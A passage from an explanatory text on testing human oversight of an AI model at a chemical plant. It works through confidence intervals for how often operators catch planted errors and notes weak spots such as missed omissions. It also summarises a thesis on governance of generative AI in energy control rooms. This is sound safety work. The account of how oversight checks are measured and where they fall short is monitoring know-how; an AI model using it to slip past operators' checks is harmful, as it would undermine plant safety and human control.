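Here p is 0.82, n is 50, and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. The result is about 69 to 90 percent.

In the earlier estimate for the chemical plant, the assistant made 200 potentially harmful errors a year, and 5 percent of those that got past the operators had no later barrier. If operators catch 82 percent, 1.8 errors a year reach the plant. The interval gives a range of 1.0 to 3.1, and a cautious company would plan for 3.1.

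If the risk assessment assumes that operators catch at least 80 percent of errors, the observed 82 percent does not support that assumption, because the interval extends below 80. With 50 planted errors, operators would have to catch 46 for the whole interval to lie above 80 percent. If their true rate is 82 percent, the company would need roughly 1,500 planted errors to show that it exceeds 80. It is more practical to assume a lower rate, such as 65 percent, and add an interlock or a second check if the plant cannot tolerate the remaining errors.

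The overall rate can also hide a weakness. Suppose operators caught 28 of the 30 planted wrong steps (93 percent) but only 13 of the 20 planted omissions (65 percent). The company might then keep the procedure search and withdraw the log summary, although the confidence interval for the omission catch rate is wide (43 to 82 percent).

A small change from one test to the next is weak evidence that operators are checking differently. If they catch 35 of the next 50 planted errors, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in six, even if they were checking as carefully as before. The company should plant more errors to find out whether checking has become less careful, and restrict the assistant's role in the meantime.

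The formula treats the 50 results as independent. If the same operator missed all nine errors, the company has probably learned more about that operator than about the rest of the crew. The detection rate will also look too high if the planted errors are easier to spot than the assistant's real ones, so the company should base the planted errors on mistakes from its own records.

### Findings from energy control rooms

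Someone in the company has to run these tests and act on the results. *Human-AI collaboration in Safety-critical Operational Decision-making* (2026), a master's thesis from Aalborg University, examined how energy companies organise the introduction of generative AI in control rooms. It draws on interviews with two practitioners, in Denmark and Germany, and an AI security researcher. The thesis presents its findings as exploratory, and three interviews are too few to show how common a problem is.

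One finding is that people form their level of trust in an assistant before it is deployed. An impressive sales demonstration could therefore affect how carefully operators check its answers months later. This is a reason to plant errors in the first weeks rather than wait for complacency to develop.

The thesis also concludes that operator training does little good until the company is able to absorb new technology. It finds that introductions fail mainly because of governance, meaning who decides and who is responsible, and it treats loss of skill as a risk for the organisation to manage. This seems right for the chemical plant, because an operator cannot schedule a drill or keep a second person on the night shift.

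Its proposed model has companies achieve technical, organisational and governance readiness in turn, and settle the governance questions before the assistant enters daily operations. That order is sensible, but a company can pass all three stages and still let the assistant's role widen a year later. The company therefore needs a named person who remains responsible for the assistant's role after the project team has left. That person should have to sign off before a manager removes the second night operator or an administrator gives the assistant write access.
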